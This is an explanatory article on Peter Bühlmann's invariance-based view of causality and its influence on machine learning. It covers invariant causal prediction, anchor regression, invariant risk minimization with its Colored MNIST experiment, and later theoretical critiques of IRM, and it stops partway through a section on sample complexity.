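# Peter Bühlmann's causal view of out-of-distribution generalization and its spread into machine learning

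## Bühlmann's argument that causal predictors are robust, 2015 to 2018

Peter Bühlmann is a Swiss statistician and professor at ETH Zurich who works on high-dimensional data, machine learning and causal inference. He developed invariant causal prediction (ICP) with Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen. ICP is a method of looking for a variable's causes among relations that stay the same across different sources of data. It became the starting point for invariant risk minimization, a 2019 proposal for neural networks.

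The work concerns distribution shift, a common problem in statistical prediction in which the data a model is used on has a different distribution from its training data. Predicting well on data from a distribution that was absent from training is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does little to ensure this, because it minimizes the average error on the pooled training data and so uses any pattern that lowers this average, including patterns that may not hold in new data.

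Suppose a hospital wants to predict the severity of an illness from a patient's age, smoking history and dose of a drug. Age and smoking contribute to the illness. The dose depends on its severity, because doctors prescribe more to sicker patients, and it may well be the best predictor of the three. But in a hospital with different prescribing rules, the same dose corresponds to a different severity, and the prediction fails. The link between dose and severity is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can change or reverse elsewhere.

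Each hospital in this example is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution. Countries, time periods and laboratory experiments can also be environments. In machine learning, training on several environments and predicting in a new one is called domain generalization.

### Causality as a worst-case prediction problem

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, the written version of his Neyman Lecture to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, starts from much the same task. The data come from a set E of observed environments. The predictions must work in a larger set F, most of which nobody has observed. If E consists of ten countries, F might be all the countries in the world; if E consists of past periods of an economy, F might include its future ones. "Work" has a strict meaning here. For a linear predictor with coefficients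 b, the aim is to solve

minimize over b: the maximum over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²],

where Yᵉ is the target variable in environment e, Xᵉ the vector of predictors, and the E before the bracket an expected value. The quantity to minimize is the worst-case risk: the largest expected prediction error over the stated set of environments.

To connect this problem with causality, Bühlmann uses a structural equation model (SEM), a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise. The direct causes of the target are called its causal parents. In the linear case, the equation for the target is Y ← Xβ + ε, where only the parents have non-zero coefficients in β and the noise ε is independent of them. The equation has an arrow instead of an equals sign because causation has a direction. Setting a parent to a new value changes Y, but setting Y to a new value doesn't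 change its parents.

Bühlmann then requires that the environments in F neither act directly on Y nor change the mechanism that links X to Y. They may change the distribution of X by any amount, and ideally they do change it. If F contains all environments of this kind, the solution of the worst-case problem is the causal parameter β.

With b = β, the prediction error is just ε, whose variance is the same in every environment. With any other b, the error also contains the term X(β − b). Some environments in F shift X enough to make this term arbitrarily large, so the worst-case risk is unbounded. In the hospital example, the error of a predictor that puts weight on the drug dose depends on the prescribing rules. A predictor based only on the causes is less accurate in the training environment, but its error variance is the same in every environment. For a formal version of the result, *Anchor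 regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019), which Bühlmann co-wrote, cites a theorem by Rojas-Carulla and co-authors.

The argument depends heavily on the class of environments F. It assumes that shifts in the predictors can be arbitrarily strong and that the environment does not directly affect the target. Real environments may meet neither condition.

### Invariant causal prediction

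The fixed error of the causal predictor is an instance of invariance, which means that the relation between the chosen predictors and the target is the same in every environment. Bühlmann traces the idea that causal variables imply invariance to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. The new step was to reason in the other direction and use invariance, which can be tested in data, to look for the causes. Bühlmann suggests that nobody had pursued this earlier because invariance was much harder to infer before today's large data sets.

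The difficulty with this reversal is that sets of variables other than the parents can also be invariant. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) dealt with this as follows.

1. Take every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, and test the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given the variables in S is the same in all observed environments.
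2. Keep each set for which the test does not reject this hypothesis at level α.
3. Return the variables that all the accepted sets have in common.

They offered two versions of the test for linear models. One fits a regression on all environments but one and checks its predictions on the environment left out. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. Neither requires knowing what distinguishes the environments or which variables an experimenter disturbed.

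Suppose that the parents of Y are X₂ and X₄, and that the test accepts both {X₂, X₄} and {X₂, X₅} because the relation between Y and the indirect cause X₅ happens to stay the same across the available environments. ICP then returns only X₂, the one variable in both sets. It misses X₄ but includes no variable that isn't a parent of Y.

If the environments satisfy the two conditions and the tests are valid, ICP's output contains only causal parents with probability at least 1 − α. The true set of parents is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts it, the intersection of the accepted sets can contain only variables from the true set. Errors on other sets don't affect this guarantee, so ICP needs no correction for testing a huge number of sets.

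The guarantee only limits false claims, so an empty answer satisfies it. With a single environment, the empty set is trivially invariant and ICP returns nothing. When environments barely differ, many sets pass the test and their intersection shrinks. Peters and colleagues proved that ICP can in principle recover all the parents of the target in a linear Gaussian model if, for instance, each of the other variables undergoes its own intervention, a demanding condition for most data. Their analysis of 4,739 American school pupils is more typical. They split the pupils into environments by distance to the nearest four-year college. The 13 attributes gave 8,192 possible sets, of which the test accepted 1,565. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree showed a significant effect on getting a bachelor's degree.

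ICP also tends to return no variables when its assumptions are violated. According to Bühlmann, if the environments act directly on the target, then with enough data the test typically rejects every set and the output is empty. If hidden variables influence both the predictors and the target, ICP may return indirect causes instead of direct ones. Both statements require faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly.

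### The yeast experiment

The best-known application uses data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each had a single gene deleted. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the target and looked for its causes among the other genes. They treated the ordinary samples and the deletion strains as two environments, and split the strains into three groups so that they never used data from a gene's deletion to predict that gene's effects. For each target, they narrowed the candidates to ten genes and then tested sets of at most three.

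The researchers also used the deletions to test the predictions. They counted a predicted pair as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. Six of ICP's eight significant pairs were correct, compared with at most two of the eight top-ranked pairs from each rival method. Random guessing would be correct 9.2% of the time. Peters and colleagues report a significance level of 0.01, after correction for the number of genes; Bühlmann's lecture gives 0.05.

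Six of the eight pairs were correct, but that is a small sample, and the proportion depended on the settings. When the researchers accepted models with a poorer fit, 9 out of 21 pairs were correct, still far above chance. The check also counts indirect effects, so it cannot confirm that the genes are parents, meaning direct causes. Because it only tests whether the method finds causes, the yeast result doesn't show how well a causal predictor's error holds up in a new environment.

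Bühlmann was struck by how few causes the method had found, only eight arrows in a network of 6,170 genes. ICP was also conservative in simulations by Peters and colleagues. Across 100 types of artificial data, it kept the rate of false selections within the intended 5%, while the rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more. But ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 cases, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

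*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) was presented at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society in May 2016 and appeared in the Society's journal that year.

### Anchor regression

In his lecture Bühlmann says the main concern with ICP is that its two conditions may be violated. Hidden variables may influence both predictors and target, environments may act on the target directly, and invariance may hold only approximately. The causal predictor also has a drawback when the conditions hold. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that it guards against shifts of any size, although real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and that on data like the training data it predicts no better than ordinary least squares and often much worse.

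Anchor regression, which they first posted as a preprint in 2018, is a compromise between the two. It needs an anchor variable A: an observed variable, such as an environment label, that influences the system and is not influenced by it. Unlike the environments in ICP, the anchor may act on anything, including the target Y and the hidden variables H. The model is linear, and the method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

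E[((I − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²].

Here P_A gives the part of a quantity that a linear function of A can predict, and I − P_A gives the rest. The objective splits the least-squares error into these two parts, and γ is the weight on the part that depends on the anchor. At γ = 1 the two parts have equal weight and the result is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 the method ignores all variation that comes from the anchor. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares, the standard estimator in economics for instrumental variables. These are variables that affect the target only through the predictors. If the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them to identify every coefficient, this limit is the causal parameter.

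The central theorem states that, for every b, the penalized risk above equals the worst-case risk over all shifts of strength up to γ, that is, over new data in which the mean square of the anchor's contribution to the system is at most γ times its value in training. This worst-case risk on unseen data can therefore be computed from the training data. However, the theorem applies only to shifts in directions in which the anchor already moved the system during training, so it does not cover new kinds of disturbance.

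A small example, close to one that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use, shows the trade. Let A and H be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let H be hidden, and let

X = A + H and Y = X + H.

The causal effect of X on Y is 1. But H raises both variables, so a regression of Y on X overstates the effect. If the prediction is bX, the error is Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H, and the penalized risk is

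γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)².

The minimum is at b = (γ + 2)/(γ + 1). Least squares (γ = 1) gives b = 1.5, γ = 7 gives b = 1.125, and b approaches the causal value of 1 as γ goes to infinity. The risks of the three predictors at different strengths of shift are as follows.

| Predictor | b | Risk on data like the training data | Risk at shift strength 7 | Risk at shift strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
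| Least squares | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.25 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 7 | 1.125 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 1.08 |
| Causal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At shift strength 7, anchor regression has a risk of 0.875, compared with 2.0 for least squares. With no shift, the same anchor solution has a risk of about 0.78, compared with 0.5 for least squares. The causal predictor has the same risk at every shift strength, but that risk is lower than least squares' only above strength 3 and lower than the anchor solution's only above strength 15.

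Bühlmann found the same pattern in a simulation with ten predictors, a hidden variable and anchors that also acted on the target. With γ = 7, and with test data in which he had multiplied the anchors by the square root of ten, anchor regression predicted substantially better than least squares. Without new perturbations in the test data it had no advantage, or a slight disadvantage. (The lecture also extends the method to nonlinear models.)

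### Diluted causality

If the anchor also acts directly on the target, so that Y = X + H + 0.5A, the first of the two conditions fails. The error becomes (1.5 − b)A + (2 − b)H, and as γ grows the solution tends to 1.5 instead of 1. At b = 1.5 the error no longer depends on the anchor, so the risk is 0.25 under a shift of any strength. The causal effect of X on Y is still 1, but a predictor that uses it has an error of 0.5A + H and a risk of 1 + 0.25γ, which grows without bound. The stable coefficient therefore differs from the causal one and predicts better. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a comparable case in which the anchor acts on the hidden variable, and the true causal effect predicted worse than least squares at every shift strength they examined.

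So the claim that causal predictors are robust holds for shifts that reach the target only through its causes. Bühlmann responded by relaxing the requirement that predictors be causal while keeping the requirement that they be robust. He calls a variable "diluted causal" for Y, a term that came from the statistician Ed George, if it has a non-zero coefficient in the limit of large γ. The definition requires only that the variable help explain the target in a stable way across many strong shifts. If one removes X from the equation for Y in the example, leaving Y = H + 0.5A, X's coefficient in this limit is 0.5, so X counts as diluted causal although it has no effect on Y.

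Bühlmann nevertheless considers these coefficients useful where true causal effects are out of reach, and places them between ordinary regression and causality in what they reveal about a system. In one of his examples, biologists want to predict how deleting single genes would change a plant's flowering time, and have data on 21,326 genes but none from deletions. A prediction that improves on regression can help them decide which experiments to run first, even if it gets the causal effects wrong. Bühlmann later became more careful about how much better the diluted version is. In the 2018 text, he called the coefficient at large γ "still a much more meaningful quantity" than the standard regression coefficient. He changed this to "often a more meaningful quantity" in the journal version, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020).

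Near the end of the lecture, Bühlmann suggests that instead of deriving invariance from causality, one could define a form of causality as invariance under a chosen class F of perturbations. He calls this proposal "perhaps thought-provoking". If F is rich enough and satisfies the two conditions, this definition picks out the same variables as the usual one. If F is too small, other sets of variables are also invariant. If the perturbations in F act directly on the target, full invariance generally fails, but the prediction error can still be stable under shifts in the anchor model, which is a weaker property. On this view, "causal" always means "stable under F". The researcher must choose F, but can test invariance only in the environments already observed.

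## Invariant risk minimization takes the idea to neural networks, 2019

ICP often confirms too few causes to predict well. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) adapted the approach to domain generalization. Its method also tests subsets of predictors for invariance, but it keeps the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out data, whereas ICP keeps only the variables that all accepted subsets share. If the training environments are identical, the new method therefore uses every predictor and ICP uses none. The group, which included Jonas Peters, proved that predicting from an invariant subset minimizes the worst-case risk over all distributions in which that subset stays invariant.

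Both methods choose among predefined variables, but a neural network that classifies images gets only pixels and has to build its own features from them. Arjovsky, Bottou and two colleagues at New York University, Facebook and Google (2019) proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), a way to train such a network to build features with a stable relation to the target.

### What IRM takes from ICP

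IRM keeps ICP's division of the data into known environments. Arjovsky and colleagues explain why this matters with pictures of cows and camels. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, a network can get a low training error by classifying the landscape, and it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass, and 90% of those from another. This difference is evidence that the background is an unreliable clue, and the standard practice of shuffling all the pictures together destroys it.

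Arjovsky and colleagues also aim for a low worst-case risk, as Bühlmann does in his lecture, but they permit slightly different environments. They allow any change to the equations of variables other than the target Y, so long as the causal graph has no cycles. They also let the noise in Y become stronger or weaker within a finite range, provided that the expected value of Y given its causal parents stays the same. They state that, over this set of environments, a predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it uses only the causal parents.

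They treat invariance as the main feature of causation, much as Bühlmann had suggested defining causality through invariance. One of their examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law holds in every experiment, but it is hard to say which of the three quantities causes which. They argue that causation in images operates between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels, so an invariant correlation in the pixels is an indirect sign of causation.

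### Their objections to ICP

Taken literally, Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to ICP is too strong. They say it assumes a meaningful causal graph over the observed variables, which pixels lack. But Peters and colleagues' guarantee covers any set of variables that satisfies their central assumption, whether or not a graph exists, and they deliberately kept the word "causality" out of that assumption. Bottou (2020) states the objection more exactly in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*. ICP takes the variables as known, and its representations "merely select a subset" of them. No subset of pixels amounts to the shape of a cow, so this objection is decisive for images.

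They also say that ICP applies only to linear models. This was true of Peters and colleagues' implementation, but a nonlinear version already existed, and the IRM paper cites it. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) compared several nonlinear tests. The most dependable one fitted a single nonlinear model to the pooled data and checked whether its residuals had the same distribution in every environment. They applied nonlinear ICP to national fertility rates, with continents as environments, and identified child mortality as a key cause. But the tests were poor at finding the causes when the target had more than two parents, and the fertility data had only nine candidate predictors, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image.

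The third complaint is that ICP may have to test every subset of the variables, so the computation grows exponentially with their number. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ subsets. Peters and colleagues had acknowledged the problem, and they dealt with it in the yeast data by preselecting genes and testing only small subsets. Both steps help with a table of measurements in which few variables matter. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) later examined the computation in terms of NP-hardness. No fast algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem.

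Finally, ICP requires the noise in the target to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic, and their first example violates it.

### An example with one cause and one effect

In this example X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ ← N(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

Each N(0, v) is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance v. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear predictors of Y in each, with their mean squared errors.

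| Predictors used | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments. Its errors are also by far the largest, so ERM puts most of its weight on X₂. These predictions are accurate until something disturbs X₂. In a new environment where X₂ is fixed at one million, a predictor that gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 estimates Y at about 909,000, although Y is still close to zero. As in Bühlmann's argument, only the causal predictor's error stays bounded.

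Minimizing the largest error over the training environments, a standard approach in robust statistics, doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the minimizer is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors, and here every such average favors X₂. Bottou describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A robust predictor is safe for mixtures of the training environments, but new data can fall outside them. For example, when some search queries become more popular every day, tomorrow's traffic lies outside any mixture of the past few days.

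ICP fails in a different way, because the changing noise acts directly on the target. With enough data, ICP rejects every subset, including the true parent, and returns nothing. Peters and colleagues had proposed an extension for interventions on the target, but it assumes these occur in only a few environments. IRM instead uses a weaker form of invariance, in which the expected value of Y given the chosen features must be the same in every environment but the spread of Y around it may vary.

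### The IRM problem and its practical version

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A data representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for regression as well.) With Rᵉ as the risk in environment e, the problem is to

minimize over Φ and w: the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

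subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

In the example, a representation that keeps only X₁ meets the constraint because the best weight on X₁ is 1 in both environments, while one that keeps both variables fails because the best weights differ between environments. A representation that always outputs zero also meets the constraint, but its errors are 20 and 40, so the first line of the problem excludes it.

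The problem is very hard to solve with a neural network, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means training a separate classifier to its optimum in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the problem in four steps.

1. They replaced the constraint with a penalty, which measures how far w is from optimal in each environment, and multiplied it by a constant λ.
2. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier for the environment, but it behaves badly. If Φ shrinks X₂ almost to nothing, the best classifier makes up for this with an enormous weight, so the penalty explodes just before the point where X₂ disappears and the solution lies. They therefore measured how far w violates the equations that define a least-squares solution, which gives a smooth function.
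3. This penalty has a loophole. Dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty tiny. They closed it by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ alone becomes the whole predictor. In the linear case, they proved, this loses no invariant predictors.
4. For squared error, the penalty is then proportional to the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w, taken at w = 1. Other losses have such a derivative too, so the same formula serves for classification.

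The result, IRMv1, is to

minimize over Φ: the sum over training environments of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down a little would lower the error in an environment. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there. One can compute this penalty along with the ordinary error while training a network, without searching over subsets.

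In the example, only two linear predictors, X₁ and the constant zero, have zero penalty in both environments. The predictor X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, the best for σ² = 10, has no penalty in that environment but a penalty of about 2.7 in the other. Its errors in the two environments add up to 1.9, compared with 30 for X₁, so X₁ has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 10. If λ is too small, the method stays close to ERM. Even with a large λ, the objective can have several local minima, including one at the zero predictor, and the result may depend on where training starts.

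Fixing w also means that IRMv1 checks only a limited kind of optimality. Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether some predictors might have both low error and a low penalty without being invariant, but left the question to future work. Later work found such predictors.

### What the linear theorem guarantees

The constraint applies only to the training environments, but the aim is to predict well in all environments. To connect the two, Arjovsky and colleagues started from Peters and colleagues' theorem on when ICP can recover all the target's parents. The new theorem also assumes linearity, but it doesn't require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

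It assumes that Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is a set of hidden features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of them. A second set of hidden features, Z₂, may be correlated with Z₁ and the noise in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. Neither set is observed directly. The input X is a d-dimensional linear mixture of the two, from which Z₁ must be recoverable. X is a simple stand-in for pixels, since no single coordinate of it has to cause Y.

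The theorem covers a linear representation Φ of rank r, which keeps r independent combinations of the d input dimensions. If one classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment, and these environments are numerous and varied enough, the theorem guarantees that the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments. There must be more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they must differ from one another in a precise sense that random subsets of one data set do not satisfy. With ten input dimensions, a representation of rank 1 needs 20 environments and one of rank 5 needs eight.

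These numbers are large for a small problem, and for a representation of fixed rank they grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. Under it, the example with X₁ and X₂ would need four environments, but two are enough. They had hoped to show that each additional environment also removes some of the false solutions for nonlinear representations, but they could not find a suitable condition and prove that it usually holds. So the theory did not cover neural networks, the models for which they had designed the method.

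### The comparison with ICP

The first experiment uses a larger version of the example, in which X₁ and X₂ have ten dimensions each and the three training environments have noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5. Arjovsky and colleagues created eight setups by varying three features of the data. They gave the methods either the variables themselves or a version scrambled by a rotation, included or left out hidden variables that influence X₁, X₂ and Y, and applied the changing noise to either Y or X₂. They measured how close each method's weights came to the true values for the causes and to zero for the effects.

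IRM was the most accurate in all eight setups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the variables, so it made small errors on the effects and large ones on the causes. A score based on the size of the weights penalizes rejecting so many variables. ICP's assumptions also hold in only one of the eight setups, the one with unscrambled variables, no hidden influences and constant noise in Y. The comparison is fair as a test of prediction, for which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had already found ICP unsuited, but their own method would have been a closer rival. The result also counts in IRM's favor because the hidden variables in half of the setups violate the conditions of its own theorem.

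### Colored MNIST

The second experiment became the best-known demonstration of IRM. It adds a misleading color to each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

1. The label is 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. In a random 25% of cases, the label is then flipped.
3. Each image is colored red or green according to its final label, but with a certain share of exceptions: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

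A classifier that reads every digit correctly is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment. One that uses only color is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise is essential because without it the digit would predict the label better than color does in training, and a network would gain less from using color.

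Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on color, and its test accuracy was far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 percentage points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy came within about six points of that of the grayscale network, which never saw the colors. Bottou (2019) had presented the idea, with similar figures, earlier that year in *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, a keynote at the major machine-learning conference ICLR. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning could reveal why the world works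 the way it does*, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 10% when the colors were reversed, while the invariant one scored about 70% with either pattern.

The experiment shows that IRMv1 can work on a nonlinear problem with only two environments, where the theory did not guarantee success. But this is an easy case because there is only one spurious feature, its strength differs clearly between the two environments, and the researchers knew which environment each image came from. The IRM network was not fully invariant, particularly where its predictions were most confident. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that an existing technique, matching the distribution of features within each class, could in principle do equally well here, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every environment.

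### When ordinary training should be enough

The paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma, who grant that ERM has a good chance of success on many image data sets, because people produced the labels by looking at the pictures. They reason that the pixels are then a cause of the label, so the relation between the two should be much the same everywhere. They expect invariance to be more useful when the label comes from another source, for example when a network has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

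Eric adds that ERM is especially useful when the network can represent a predictor that makes no errors in any environment. Such a predictor is also the best invariant one, so reducing the training error to zero is a step toward finding it, although this "would require data from lots of environments". No such predictor exists for Colored MNIST, because a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. The students also have doubts about models too simple for their task. If Y is the square of X and the model is linear, the only invariant predictor is zero, even though X is the only cause of Y. Eric would then use cross-validation to reduce the weight of the penalty and "fall back to good old ERM".

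## Proofs and benchmarks test invariant learning, 2020 to 2026

Arjovsky and colleagues left two questions about IRM open. Their theorem did not cover neural networks, and they did not know whether IRMv1 could accept a predictor that is not invariant. Theorists answered both questions within two years, and the answers were mostly unfavorable to IRM.

Each answer may count against the invariance principle, the idea shared with Bühlmann that invariant predictors have the lowest worst-case risk. Or it may count only against the IRM objective as a way to find such predictors, or against neither the principle nor the objective but only IRMv1's gradient penalty.

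### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed classification in a simple model of an image. The label y is 1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

The invariant features z_c, such as the shape of a cow, have the same μ_c and σ_c in every environment. The environmental features z_e, such as the background, have a mean and variance that change between environments. The learner receives only a mixture x = f(z_c, z_e), from which it could in principle recover both sets of features. It has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the method, not a shortage of examples.

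When f is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features, every useful linear predictor that meets IRM's constraint uses none of the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. If the environments do not outnumber the environmental features and the means are linearly independent, some predictor uses those features, meets the constraint exactly and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM wrongly selects it over the invariant one.

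For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. For y = 1, their means are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in the other. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier gives it the same weight in both and the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. In a new environment with means of −1 and −3, the sum has mean −4 and points to the wrong label. A third training environment with means of 2 and 5 would prevent this, because the sum's mean there would be 7 and no other combination of the two features would satisfy the constraint.

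This count is better than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, which grows with the number of pixels. But it is still a lower limit, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real images to have far more environmental features than there are training environments. They proved that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can meet the constraint and beat the invariant predictor in training.

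The linear result is evidence against the IRM objective, not the invariance principle. It holds even with the exact constraint and unlimited data, but the predictor based on z_c still has the lowest worst-case risk in this model. The problem is that a predictor can be invariant in the training environments without being invariant everywhere. ICP has the same ambiguity, but its intersection step discards the doubtful variables. IRM instead keeps the accepted solution with the lowest error, which here is not invariant everywhere.

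For nonlinear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant on the training data but is not. In each training environment, they drew a ball around the mean of the environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all the data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and is the ERM predictor outside them. With 100 environmental features and one choice of radius, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside, so the penalty is tiny. But if a new environment's mean is far enough from the training means, almost all of its data falls outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong at least about 97% of the time.

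This theorem concerns the penalized form of the objective and shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. The failure has a more basic cause than the penalty, however. Training data cannot determine what a flexible network does where there are no data, whether it is trained with ERM or IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues added that ERM could be expected to do as well as IRM if the training environments covered all the possibilities. They extended their results to several proposed successors of IRM, including risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in error between environments. They still called invariant causal prediction "a promising approach".

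### A predictor that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that invariant risk minimization can fail even when the input is only two bits. They reduced Colored MNIST to a label, a digit and a color, each equal to 1 or −1. The digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The color disagrees with the label in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% of cases in the test environment. The digit therefore predicts the label better than the color does even in training, which should make the problem easier than the original Colored MNIST.

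Let a be the predictor's output when digit and color are both 1, and b its output when the digit is 1 and the color is −1, with the signs reversed in the two mirror cases. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β. If they are equal for two values of β, the terms with β and the terms without it must match separately:

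0.8(b² − a²) = b − a and 0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b.

The first equation holds if a = b or if a + b = 1.25. With a = b, the second equation gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor a = b = 0.8, which ignores color. With a + b = 1.25, it gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the same values swapped. These last two predictors depend on color and still have no penalty. Since β no longer appears in the equations, they also have no penalty in any other environment of this kind, so adding such environments cannot rule them out.

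| Predictor | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss in the test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss is half the mean squared error. IRMv1 picks the color-dependent predictor because that predictor has a lower training error than the invariant one, and it relies on color more than ERM does. All three predictors assign the same labels, which are right 90% of the time in every environment, so relying on color harms their confidence but not their accuracy.

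IRMv1 accepts this predictor because it checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help. At β = 0.2, the average label is 0.946 when digit and color are both 1, and 0.385 when only the digit is 1. The predictor outputs 0.956 and 0.294, which are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel under scaling. The full IRM objective rejects this predictor because it allows any classifier on top of the representation, including one that corrects the two cases separately. The example therefore exposes a flaw only in IRMv1 and the linear classifier behind it. Fixing w at 1 keeps every invariant predictor but also admits some that are not invariant.

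Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on colored digits with the same proportions. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the calculation suggests IRMv1 would do worse. With the original proportions, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM.

Another of their examples, for the full IRM objective, has two predictors that use different features and are both invariant in every environment. One always has a loss of 0.47. The other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second predictor, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50. The difference is small, but the example shows that when several predictors are invariant, invariance alone doesn't identify the one with the lowest worst-case risk.

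### When IRM has the advantage

At about the same time, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) published a more favorable analysis, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, and found that the amount of data each method needs depends on the type of shift.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between all the inputs and the target stays the same, as Arjovsky and colleagues expected for pictures labeled by people. ERM and IRM then approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. But in the models that Ahuja and colleagues studied, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data if some inputs are effects of the target, or if hidden variables influence both the inputs and the target. In those cases, IRM gets close to the invariant predictor with a finite sample.

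Finite samples require a looser constraint. Kamath and colleagues took a case in which linear IRM finds the invariant predictor and changed the proportions in the environments by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling noise might. After that change, only the zero predictor met the constraint. Ahuja and colleagues therefore allowed a penalty of up to a small number ε. As ε shrinks, the distance from the ideal predictor falls in proportion to √ε, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². By this bound, halving the distance can take 16 times as much data.

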